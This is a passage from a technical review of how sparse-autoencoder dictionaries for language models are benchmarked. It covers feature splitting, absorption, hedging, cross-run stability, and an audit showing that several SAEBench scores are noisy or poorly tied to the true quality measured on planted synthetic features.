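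A coverage score is hard to interpret without knowing how common the concepts are. The same dictionary will have higher coverage on a list with iron, gold and oxygen than on one with lutetium and hafnium. Ready-made datasets are mostly about common topics, so high coverage on them likely overstates how much of the model's knowledge the dictionary covers. But the dictionary's output may still contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that several related features can represent a concept together, as features for London, local government and north-east England might do for a particular borough.

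Coverage can also be measured in the other direction, as the share of features that match a concept on the list, and this share is often much lower. A list of 113 concepts can't provide a different match for each latent in a dictionary of a million. Most of the latents will be untested, and an average over the matched ones describes only a small and probably unusual part of the dictionary.

### When the list decides the verdict

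The same feature can count as monosemantic with one list of concepts and polysemantic with another. Suppose two features each fire on 100 texts. The first fires on 60 about lakes and 40 about rivers, and the second on 60 about lakes and 40 about tax law. A benchmark matches a feature to a concept if the concept is present in at least 30% of the texts on which the feature fires. It counts a feature as monosemantic if it has one match and polysemantic if it has more.

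| Concepts on the list | Lakes-and-rivers feature | Lakes-and-tax feature |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies of water, tax law, roads | 1 match: monosemantic | 2 matches: polysemantic |
| Lakes, rivers, tax law, roads | 2 matches: polysemantic | 2 matches: polysemantic |
| Lakes, roads | 1 match: monosemantic | 1 match: monosemantic |
| Bodies of water, lakes, rivers, tax law | 3 matches: polysemantic | 3 matches: polysemantic |

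Most people would say that the first feature stands for one concept and the second for two, but only the first list gives this result. Splitting bodies of water into lakes and rivers makes the first feature look polysemantic, and dropping rivers and tax law makes the second look monosemantic. Including both the broad concept and its parts counts the same firings more than once.

Benchmarks can reduce these problems by reporting the share of firings that no listed concept explains. With the list of lakes and roads, this would be 40% for both features, a clear sign that a concept is missing. Someone would still have to read the texts to learn that the missing concept is closely related in one case and unrelated in the other. Overlap is easier to handle, because a benchmark can record which concepts contain which others and count a broad concept and its parts as one match.

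In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) studied a model of satellite images and took their concepts from 14 published maps, which classify land as cropland, water, built-up areas and so on. They merged similar classes into 20 groups because the maps partly contradict one another. A feature matched a class if its AUROC for that class was at least 0.65 or if it was reliably inactive on the class, and it matched a group if it matched any class in the group. Without the merging, a feature for water could have matched the water class on several maps and looked polysemantic.

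The coordinates of the original model matched a median of 12 of the 20 groups. Of the 672 features counted from the main autoencoder, 88% matched at most one group, but this figure consists mostly of the 80% that matched none. Only 8% matched exactly one. The features that matched none could represent concepts that no map includes, a small part of a class, or nothing recognisable.

An autoencoder with random, untrained decoder directions did equally well, with 89% of its features matching at most one group. Benson and colleagues attribute this to sparsity alone. For a feature that is either on or off, the AUROC is $0.5 + (r - f)/2$, where $r$ is its recall and $f$ is its false-alarm rate. The feature must therefore fire on at least 30% of a class to reach 0.65, even with no false alarms. The average feature in these autoencoders fires on only 1.6% of pixels. Merging classes can't help such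 a feature, because it has to match a class before it can match a group.

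## What happens when the benchmark's concepts are broader or narrower than the model's?

Concept lists can differ in granularity, meaning how broad or narrow their concepts are. One list might include "bodies of water" where another has "lakes" and "rivers". A mismatch in granularity is probably the biggest obstacle to a one-to-one test, because even a perfect dictionary fails it if its concepts are broader or narrower than those on the list.

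Suppose a list contains "dog", and a dictionary has ten perfect latents for ten equally common breeds. The best match for "dog" fires on only one breed, so it has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18. If the list instead contains the ten breeds and the dictionary has one perfect latent for dogs, that latent is the best match for every breed, with a precision of 0.10, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.18. Every latent in both cases stands for a single concept, despite the low F1. Because F1 is the same in both cases, precision and recall are needed to tell them apart.

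### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary has several narrower latents in a larger one. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, they found three base64 latents instead, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a similar case in Gemma Scope, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on those that start with a capital "L". They don't consider this a problem, since both latents are easy to find and some users might prefer two. That seems right. A split is a legitimate finer division if someone can state the boundary in words and the narrower latents together cover the whole concept; otherwise it is an error.

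Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by training k-sparse probes and checking whether adding one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one raised it by less than 0.01.

Whether an extra latent passes this threshold depends on how much of the concept it covers, not on whether the boundary between the latents makes sense. Suppose 1,000 tokens start with S, and a latent fires on 700 of them and on nothing else, for an F1 of 0.82. Adding a latent that covers another 200 raises F1 to 0.95, which counts as a split. If the added latent instead covers only one word that occurs ten times, F1 rises by less than 0.01, which doesn't count. If that word occurred 200 times, it would count as a split, even though it is odd for a "starts with S" latent to skip one word.

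A benchmark can credit legitimate splits by matching groups of latents to a concept, as Klotz and colleagues did for images. It should also report the group's size and the score of the best single latent.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent doesn't activate on some cases of its concept because a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin and colleagues discovered this with a spelling task. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word for the model to complete in the same way. They then read the activations at the new word, from which the first letter can be identified with an ordinary probe.

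One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", even though the "starts with S" probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, a latent that fires on variants of "short" was active. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activations.

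To check that the model used this information, they deleted latents one at a time and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the others. Deleting the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while deleting any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent. So the model was getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that most people would label as just the word "short".

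Absorption happens because it makes the autoencoder's activity sparser at no cost to reconstruction. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The general latent has encoder direction $u - \delta v$ and decoder direction $u$. The specific latent has encoder direction $v$ and decoder direction $v + \delta u$. On another S word, the activations are $u$ and only the general latent fires, at strength 1. On "short", the activations are $u + v$, the general latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the specific one at 1, so the reconstruction is

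$$(1-\delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$$

This is exact for every value of $\delta$. If $p_{\text{both}}$ is the share of inputs with both concepts and $p_{\text{general}}$ the share with only the general one, the average total activity is

$$p_{\text{both}}(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{general}}$$

With shares of 0.05 and 0.20, activity falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, where the general latent does not fire on "short" at all. (These figures omit the factor $\|d_i\|$ in the standard penalty. With it, the penalty still falls, to about 0.27.) A small autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues trained on artificial data with these frequencies learned this pattern, but it recovered all the concepts correctly when they occurred independently. A variant of Top-K also showed absorption, even though it has no activity penalty, presumably because absorption frees one of the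 limited number of active latents.

Absorption can also be partial. In another artificial test, the specific concept came with the general one 95% of the time. The general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present and at 1.00 when the general concept appeared alone.

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption in language models as follows:

1. Train an ordinary probe for each letter.
2. Use k-sparse probing to find the main latent for the letter, or several if the concept has split.
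3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
4. For each of these tokens, estimate how much deleting each active latent would hurt the model's answer.
5. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. If the probe is right on 1,000 S words, the main latent misses 190 of them, and 60 of those pass step 5, the rate is 6%.

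They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, and varied a lot between letters. The measured rate is likely an underestimate, because the method misses cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or where the main latent still fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has by then copied the first letter to a later token, so deletions at the word itself have little effect.

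A latent with this kind of gap can easily be labeled simply "words that start with S", because every text on which it fires fits that label and few random texts will contain the words it misses. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test would find the gap only if a generated text happened to use one of those words. This matters most for monitoring, where a latent for deception could fire on every example a researcher checks and still miss one specific kind of deception that has its own latent.

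A recall of 0.90 could mean that the latent misses a random tenth of cases or every case of one kind, so partial credit for recall isn't enough. A benchmark should also list the missed cases and check which latents are active on them. It can then measure how much of the concept those latents carry. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports such a score as a fraction, based on how much latents outside the main group contribute along the probe's direction. It separately reports full absorption, where the main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the concept. This method needs no deletions, so it can be used in any layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the contributions it measures.

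### Two latents that look fine separately

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that helps people check automatic labels, and describes a similar gap that an expert found by comparing two latents. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B, one latent fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another fired only on "state". Each had an accurate label, and a benchmark that tested them separately would probably have passed both. But the first latent seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", and no sensible concept has that boundary. Kim and colleagues call this incoherent splitting.

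This looks very much like absorption, although nobody tested whether the model gets the spelling of "state" from the second latent. The second latent is arguably fine, since "state" is a reasonable concept. The first latent is the faulty one, but the reason is visible only in the second. A benchmark should therefore compare what related latents fire on, as well as score each one.

Three experts used the tool to classify the whole dictionary, labelling some latents by hand and using a classifier to extend their labels to the rest. This produced 57, 18 and 42 incoherent splits, each under 0.4% of the dictionary. The true share could be considerably higher. By default, the tool only offers pairs whose decoder directions have a similarity above 0.40, and the absorbing latent for "short" had low similarity to the "starts with S" direction. The classifiers were also unreliable. On 233 latents that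 a researcher and a language model had re-examined, the classifiers' labels had an average F1 across categories of 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own labels.

### Feature hedging

Absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries, but small dictionaries have a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has too few latents for two correlated concepts, training mixes part of one concept into the latent for the other.

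Minimizing reconstruction error causes a latent to mix concepts that tend to occur together. For example, suppose a dictionary has a single latent, whose encoder and decoder share one direction, and the inputs contain two concepts at right angles. The general concept occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with the specific one in another 10%. If the latent points along the general concept, it makes no error on the first group and misses the specific concept entirely on the second, for an average squared error of 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. If it turns about 17 degrees towards the specific concept, the error rises to 0.08 on the first group but falls to 0.45 on the second, for an average of 0.07. The mixture therefore has the lower error, and a sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the latent instead includes a negative amount of the second.

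Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary, then continuing to train both the enlarged and original dictionaries on the same text. They measured how far the old latents' decoder directions had moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions. In one case, a new latent for CSS stylesheets had its largest effect on an old latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages mostly use to link stylesheets.

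Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it never measured zero, even with 65,536. The low values for wide dictionaries are weaker evidence of hedging than the trend is. Trained latents probably point towards the more heavily used parts of the activation space, so ordinary training noise could move old latents in those directions more than in random ones.

A benchmark that only checks when a latent fires can miss hedging. In the example with one latent, the specific concept never occurs without the general one, so the latent still fires on exactly the right inputs and can have a perfect F1. But its decoder direction contains some of the specific concept, so adding or deleting the latent changes both concepts. Detecting this requires a benchmark that uses interventions, such as RAVEL or Targeted Probe Perturbation.

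Matryoshka autoencoders discourage absorption because their inner dictionaries must reconstruct the activations on their own, but these dictionaries are narrow, which increases hedging. Giving each inner dictionary about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved sparse probing and Targeted Probe Perturbation scores over both the standard Matryoshka design and an ordinary autoencoder. Spurious Correlation Removal scores were best with more weight on the inner dictionaries, and the researchers could not explain why.

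### Is there a right set of units?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of units that can't be broken down further. If a model had such a set, researchers could at least agree on what granularity to aim for.

To test completeness, they inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Latents whose decoder directions were unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size, including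 one for "make sure". Small dictionaries therefore miss some concepts entirely, in addition to representing others too broadly.

To test whether latents can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

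They attribute such combinations to sparsity. A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can have a latent for each of the nine combinations and use only one for the same square.

This is good evidence that decoder directions have shared parts, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" isn't a proper unit. The meta-latents explain only 55% of the variance in the directions, which leaves much of what distinguishes one latent from another unexplained. Absorption would also produce some of these parts. If the "Einstein" latent has absorbed "starts with E", that concept will appear in its decoder direction even though the latent fires only on Einstein. A benchmark can reasonably count this latent as a perfect match for "Einstein", but deleting the latent may also remove other concepts.

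### Do retrained dictionaries agree?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested uniqueness more directly. They trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, choosing the pairing that gave the highest average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were matched to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

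Dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, and dictionaries of 32,000 for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the others. The shared fraction was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was higher for standard ReLU autoencoders than for Top-K ones.

Shared latents had higher detection scores on average, but some unshared latents were also interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label had a detection score of 0.865, although its closest counterpart in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. If a benchmark included this concept, one dictionary would pass and the other would fail because of the random seed.

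Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that counting latents exaggerates the disagreement. They found that the latents that reappear across training runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the others mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. The unstable latents also tend to lie in regions of the activation space that reappear across runs, so two dictionaries may describe the same region with different sets of directions.

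### The atomic-features theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of a right set of units. They assume that a model represents each text $x$ as a sum of a few directions out of a very large fixed set:

$$f(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\, a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of an atomic feature, or atom, and $z_i(x)$ is how strongly that atom is present. At most $K$ atoms are present in any text. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other dictionary can represent every text exactly with fewer than $K$ active directions, and any smaller dictionary would need at least $2K$.

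One condition is that the strengths of atoms that occur together vary freely, which rules out the blue-square problem. A single "blue square" direction can reproduce blue and square exactly if both are always present at strength 1, but not if one can be strong while the other is weak. Real autoencoders only have to reconstruct approximately, though, so a combined latent could still be worthwhile when the strengths vary only a little.

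Their main result, the recovery principle, says that a dictionary too small to hold every atom will still find the most common ones. If $p_i$ is the share of texts containing atom $i$, and $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares for every atom outside the $m$ most common, then a well-trained dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant. The theory makes three predictions:

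- Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different data should share latents for the concepts that are common in both.
- A large enough dictionary should have latents for both general concepts and their special cases.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The first two held to a considerable extent, as the table shows. All the comparisons use a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, but Peng and colleagues apply it only to decoder directions.

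| Study | Dictionaries compared | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, same data, different starting weights | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, same data, different starting weights | 42% |
| Peng and colleagues | 4,096 latents against every larger dictionary | 69% and 73% (two models) |
| Peng and colleagues | 16,384 latents, different training data | 26% to 59% |

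The last row is close to what Paulo and Belrose found, so the two sides disagree mainly about how to interpret the numbers. Peng and colleagues consider an overlap of 26% to 59% impressive because the training data differed and an older method, principal component analysis, reached at most 15%, whereas Paulo and Belrose consider a similar overlap disappointing because the data were identical. The 69% and 73% figures don't resolve this disagreement, since they concern the latents of a small dictionary, which should mostly stand for common concepts. The theory doesn't imply that the rarer latents of a large dictionary will be stable. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently firing latents tended to be shared and the rarest tended not to be, which fits the theory, but many fairly frequent latents were also unshared.

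For the third prediction, they used labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. The average F1 at every level of each hierarchy was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some general latents got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered. In a dictionary of 512 latents, the latent for texts beginning with "a" fired on at least 88% of the examples for each of four two-letter beginnings. With 2,048 latents, it fired on only 24% of the examples beginning with "ab", which now had their own latent. The general concept returned in much larger dictionaries.

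This looks like absorption that goes away as dictionaries get larger, while Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries. The difference may be due to too few active latents in Peng and colleagues' small dictionaries, rather than to dictionary size. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents in small dictionaries and up to 128 in the largest, and the temporary loss disappeared when they gave the small ones 128 as well.

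All of these tests used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. Most of the benchmarks for language models study activations at single tokens in a model that predicts the next token. The theory could apply to those models too, but these experiments don't show that it does. Until someone repeats the experiments on them, a benchmark should test several dictionary sizes and several training runs, and report how often each concept has a matching feature. A match in nearly every dictionary is better evidence that a concept is a real unit than a high score in a single dictionary.

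### Scoring hierarchies

If "tennis" and "tennis racket" are both valid concepts for a latent, a benchmark can test whether their latents are related the way a general concept and its special case should be. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of such tests. For example, the general latent should be active whenever the specific one is, and their activations should increase together.

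Grandien and colleagues tried the tests on autoencoders for image encoders. About a third of the latents in an ordinary Top-K autoencoder fitted into a sensible hierarchy, but most hierarchies had only two levels. Even when a general latent and a specific one were both active, their strengths were often inconsistent, and a strong specific latent tended to suppress the general one. They call this soft absorption. In an autoencoder with a hierarchy built into its design, general and specific latents fired together more reliably, but the "specific" latents usually weren't more specific in meaning.

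The other hierarchies link latents that often fire together, so they would not link a specific latent to a general one that is always silent when the specific one fires. The results therefore can't show how common this complete absorption is.

They measure specificity with Pach and colleagues' MonoSemanticity score and treat latents with lower scores as more general. If that is right, ranking latents by this score in a benchmark partly rewards narrowness, and comparing latents only with others of similar breadth would be fairer.

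### Concepts that form curved surfaces

Some concepts don't divide naturally into units. Temperature varies continuously, and days of the week form a cycle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for such concepts lie along manifolds (curves and curved surfaces). When they gradually moved the activations from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

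A dictionary can represent a manifold in two clean ways. A small fixed group of latents can be active everywhere on the manifold, with their strengths giving the position, or each latent can cover its own stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mix the two, with many overlapping latents. When the manifold was calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that fired on every tenth year, according to its last digit, and others that tracked the decade.

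A latent might fire on 1913, 1923 and 1933 but not on the years between. It would look polysemantic when tested against a list of historical periods and have poor recall when tested against "years". It makes sense only together with the latents for decades. For concepts like this, a benchmark should score how well a group of latents recovers a position on the concept's manifold, and how many latents it needs.

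The groups are hard to find. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of finding them, using nine latents for colours, days and temperature. Measures based on which latents tend to fire together or separately distinguished the three concepts best, while similarity between decoder directions failed to distinguish them. The test was small, but it is a reason to be cautious about methods that use decoder directions to find related latents, as DECODE does when it selects pairs for people to read.

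## Do the benchmarks pass tests of their own?

Researchers can test a benchmark by giving it features whose quality they already know and checking whether the scores match that quality. They can also give it features that ought to fail, such as random ones, and check that they do.

### Planted features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so a test with known answers needs artificial activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, make them from 16,384 features that they define in advance. Each feature has its own direction $d_i$, but the space has only 768 dimensions, so the features are in superposition. An activation is the sum of the features that fire, plus a fixed offset $b$:

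$$a = b + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

The strength $c_i$ is zero for all but the about 34 features that fire at a time. Each feature gets a number drawn from a normal distribution and fires if that number is above a threshold set by its firing rate. For a feature that fires on 2.5% of inputs, the threshold is about 1.96. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to fire together.

Most of the features, 10,880 of them, also belong to a hierarchy of 128 trees. Each tree has one feature at the top, four below it, 16 below those and 64 at the bottom. A feature can fire only if its parent does, and two features with the same parent never fire together. This imitates concepts like "dog", "spaniel" and "poodle", since a spaniel is always a dog and never a poodle.

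Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing autoencoders with 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They score each autoencoder against the planted features in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs each latent with a different feature so that the directions match as well as possible overall, and then averages the similarity over the $n$ pairs:

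$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, and all directions have length 1. The other score treats each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature and averages the F1 scores. If two latents both point exactly at one feature and fire exactly when it does, both get a perfect F1, but MCC penalises the duplicate because it matches only one latent to each feature.

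The highest average F1 of any design was about 0.88, from Matryoshka autoencoders, compared with 0.97 for ordinary probes trained on the 4,096 most common features. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the planted features overlap more, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its match to the true features got worse. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

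### Five requirements

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used this data, along with real language models, to audit six of the scores in SAEBench. (Chanin also worked on SAEBench itself.) The audit sets five requirements for a good score:

1. It should rise with the autoencoder's true quality, where that is known.
2. It should rise as the autoencoder trains.
3. It should stay the same when someone reruns the test on the same autoencoder with a different random seed.
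4. It should differ between autoencoders by much more than it fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next.
5. It should rank autoencoders the same way under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable.

To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 latents. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the five scores. If someone tests two autoencoders once each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, the difference has to exceed

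$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

to be significant at the usual 5% level. The table gives this smallest reliable difference for some of the scores. The number of latents is how many the probe uses or how many the test deletes.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
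| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 |

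Targeted Probe Perturbation is the noisiest of these benchmarks. With 50 latents, one autoencoder would need to score nearly twice as high as another for a single run of each to distinguish them. With 10 latents, the required difference is larger than the score itself.

The automated interpretability score is steady even though van der Ben and colleagues found the scores of single features unreliable, because SAEBench averages over 1,000 latents and the errors mostly cancel. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores are each much noisier than their average, so they must tend to move in opposite directions from run to run.

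Averaging three runs of each autoencoder lowers the threshold to about $2.3\,s$. (Chanin gives $1.6\,s$, which doesn't follow from the audit's own formula.) However, these thresholds cover only the noise in the test. Training the same design again produces a different autoencoder, which adds more variation.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin then trained four autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, each on 1.5 billion tokens, and tested 28 saved versions of each. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active latents on average. Most scores rose with training, including sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL's overall score.

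Targeted Probe Perturbation scores rose for all four autoencoders with 10 or fewer latents deleted, but fell for all four with 50 or more deleted. Spurious Correlation Removal scores also fell for all four with 50 or more deleted, and for both BatchTopK autoencoders with 10 or 20 deleted. At 20, the number Karvonen and colleagues focus on, Targeted Probe Perturbation scores fell for one of the BatchTopK autoencoders.

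Chanin treats this as an obvious failure, since it would mean that training makes autoencoders worse. A possible defence is that longer training could spread a concept over more latents, for example through absorption, which should lower the score on a test that deletes a fixed number of latents. Training curves alone can't rule this out, because nobody knows the true quality of these autoencoders.

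### Telling similar autoencoders apart

New designs usually differ from old ones in small ways, so Chanin also compared four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed only in the number of nested dictionaries used at each training step. Each version had three training runs with different random seeds. The variance of a score can then be split into parts due to the version, the training seed, and fluctuation between checkpoints.

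The audit covers 34 scores, counting each test at each setting separately. In simulations of pure noise, the version accounted for more than 20% of the variance in fewer than one in a thousand trials. In the audit, it exceeded 20% for only seven of the 34 scores. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error. The other three, at 25% to 27%, were RAVEL's overall score and sae-probes with one and five latents. For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the version accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%.

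For nine scores, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. That is fewer than the 13 or so expected by chance, since three random picks from four versions would all differ 37.5% of the time. Chanin uses the count only as an illustration.

The four versions may also isolate concepts about equally well, in which case even a perfect benchmark wouldn't separate them. The disagreement between scores is harder to dismiss. On the four very different autoencoders, the scores' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. On the four similar ones, the average was 0.08, and the rankings from sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4. Anyone who reports a small improvement on one of these scores should at least show that it appears in several training runs.

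Of the scores meant to measure the quality of the latents, sae-probes was the most reliable. Its scores varied 5.4 to 6.6 times as much between the four different autoencoders as between checkpoints. The ratio was 2.8 to 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Chanin attributes the reliability of sae-probes to its 113 datasets, compared with only a handful for ordinary sparse probing, and to a more careful way of fitting the probe. Even sae-probes is noisy compared with reconstruction error, which had a ratio of 14.2.

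### Agreement with the known answers

To check the first requirement, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders, five designs at seven levels of sparsity, on the SynthSAEBench data and built artificial versions of three tests. The sparse probing version used questions such as "is feature 1,347 firing?" Some questions combined features, because a concept like "the letter L" may be a union of two things the model represents separately. The Targeted Probe Perturbation version used groups of four features with the same parent, and the Spurious Correlation Removal version used pairs of features from different trees.

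The table shows the rank correlation between each test and the two ground-truth scores, for features common enough to fit in the dictionary.

| Test | Latents used | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 | 0.31 / 0.46 / −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.48 / 0.68 / 0.87 | 0.47 / 0.37 / 0.51 |
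| Targeted Probe Perturbation | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 | −0.69 / −0.57 / −0.49 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 | 0.41 / −0.34 / −0.42 |

Sparse probing follows MCC fairly well, but it does little to distinguish between good autoencoders. With 16 latents, nearly all the autoencoders had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing follows F1 less closely, which makes sense because the probe can learn to ignore weak firings that count as false alarms in F1.

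No setting of Targeted Probe Perturbation did well on both the planted data and Gemma. With 10 latents, its score rose during training but was unrelated to MCC, and with 500, its score was related to MCC but fell during training. The score was still related to MCC when the groups were made up of rare features that the dictionary had no room for, which suggests it responds to something other than how well the dictionary represents those concepts.

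Spurious Correlation Removal with 10 latents has a respectable correlation of 0.65, but it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Chanin built this dictionary so that its decoder directions are the 4,096 most common planted features and its latents fire exactly when those features do. With 500 latents, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. This also weakens the defence of the score's fall during training. A dictionary that spread concepts over many latents should have a lower MCC, but on this data the lower scores tended to go to dictionaries with a higher MCC.

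One possible reason is that the test deletes a fixed number of latents. In a perfect dictionary, deleting very few latents removes a concept, so most of those the test deletes may represent other things. In a messier dictionary, more of the deleted latents carry part of the concept.

Chanin also reports that the correlation between Spurious Correlation Removal and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 on three variants of the planted data, and concludes that the score is fragile. This is weaker evidence, because each variant had only five trained autoencoders, and a rank correlation of five items varies a lot by chance.

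This test doesn't work for automated interpretability or RAVEL. Automated interpretability needs real text for an explainer to read, and the planted activations don't come from any text. RAVEL needs a language model that answers questions about Tokyo and Paris. For these two benchmarks, the audit can show that the scores are steady and rise with training, but not that they follow true quality.

### Does planted data resemble a language model?

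Defenders of a benchmark that failed can object that the planted data is unrealistic, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso partly agree. Every planted feature is a single straight direction, whereas models seem to represent years and days of the week as curves. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, so the settings are educated guesses. Still, the data reproduces several patterns seen in real autoencoders. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders learn good latents despite poor reconstruction, and ordinary probes outperform latents.

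They describe the data as a lower bound. Sparse autoencoders were designed for this situation, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. That argument holds only if the task is possible, and a separate study suggests it is. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) planted concepts in superposition and gave the true directions to a method that infers the active concepts separately for each input. The method recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in combinations absent from the training data. It still fell short when given the directions an autoencoder had learned, because many of those were badly wrong.

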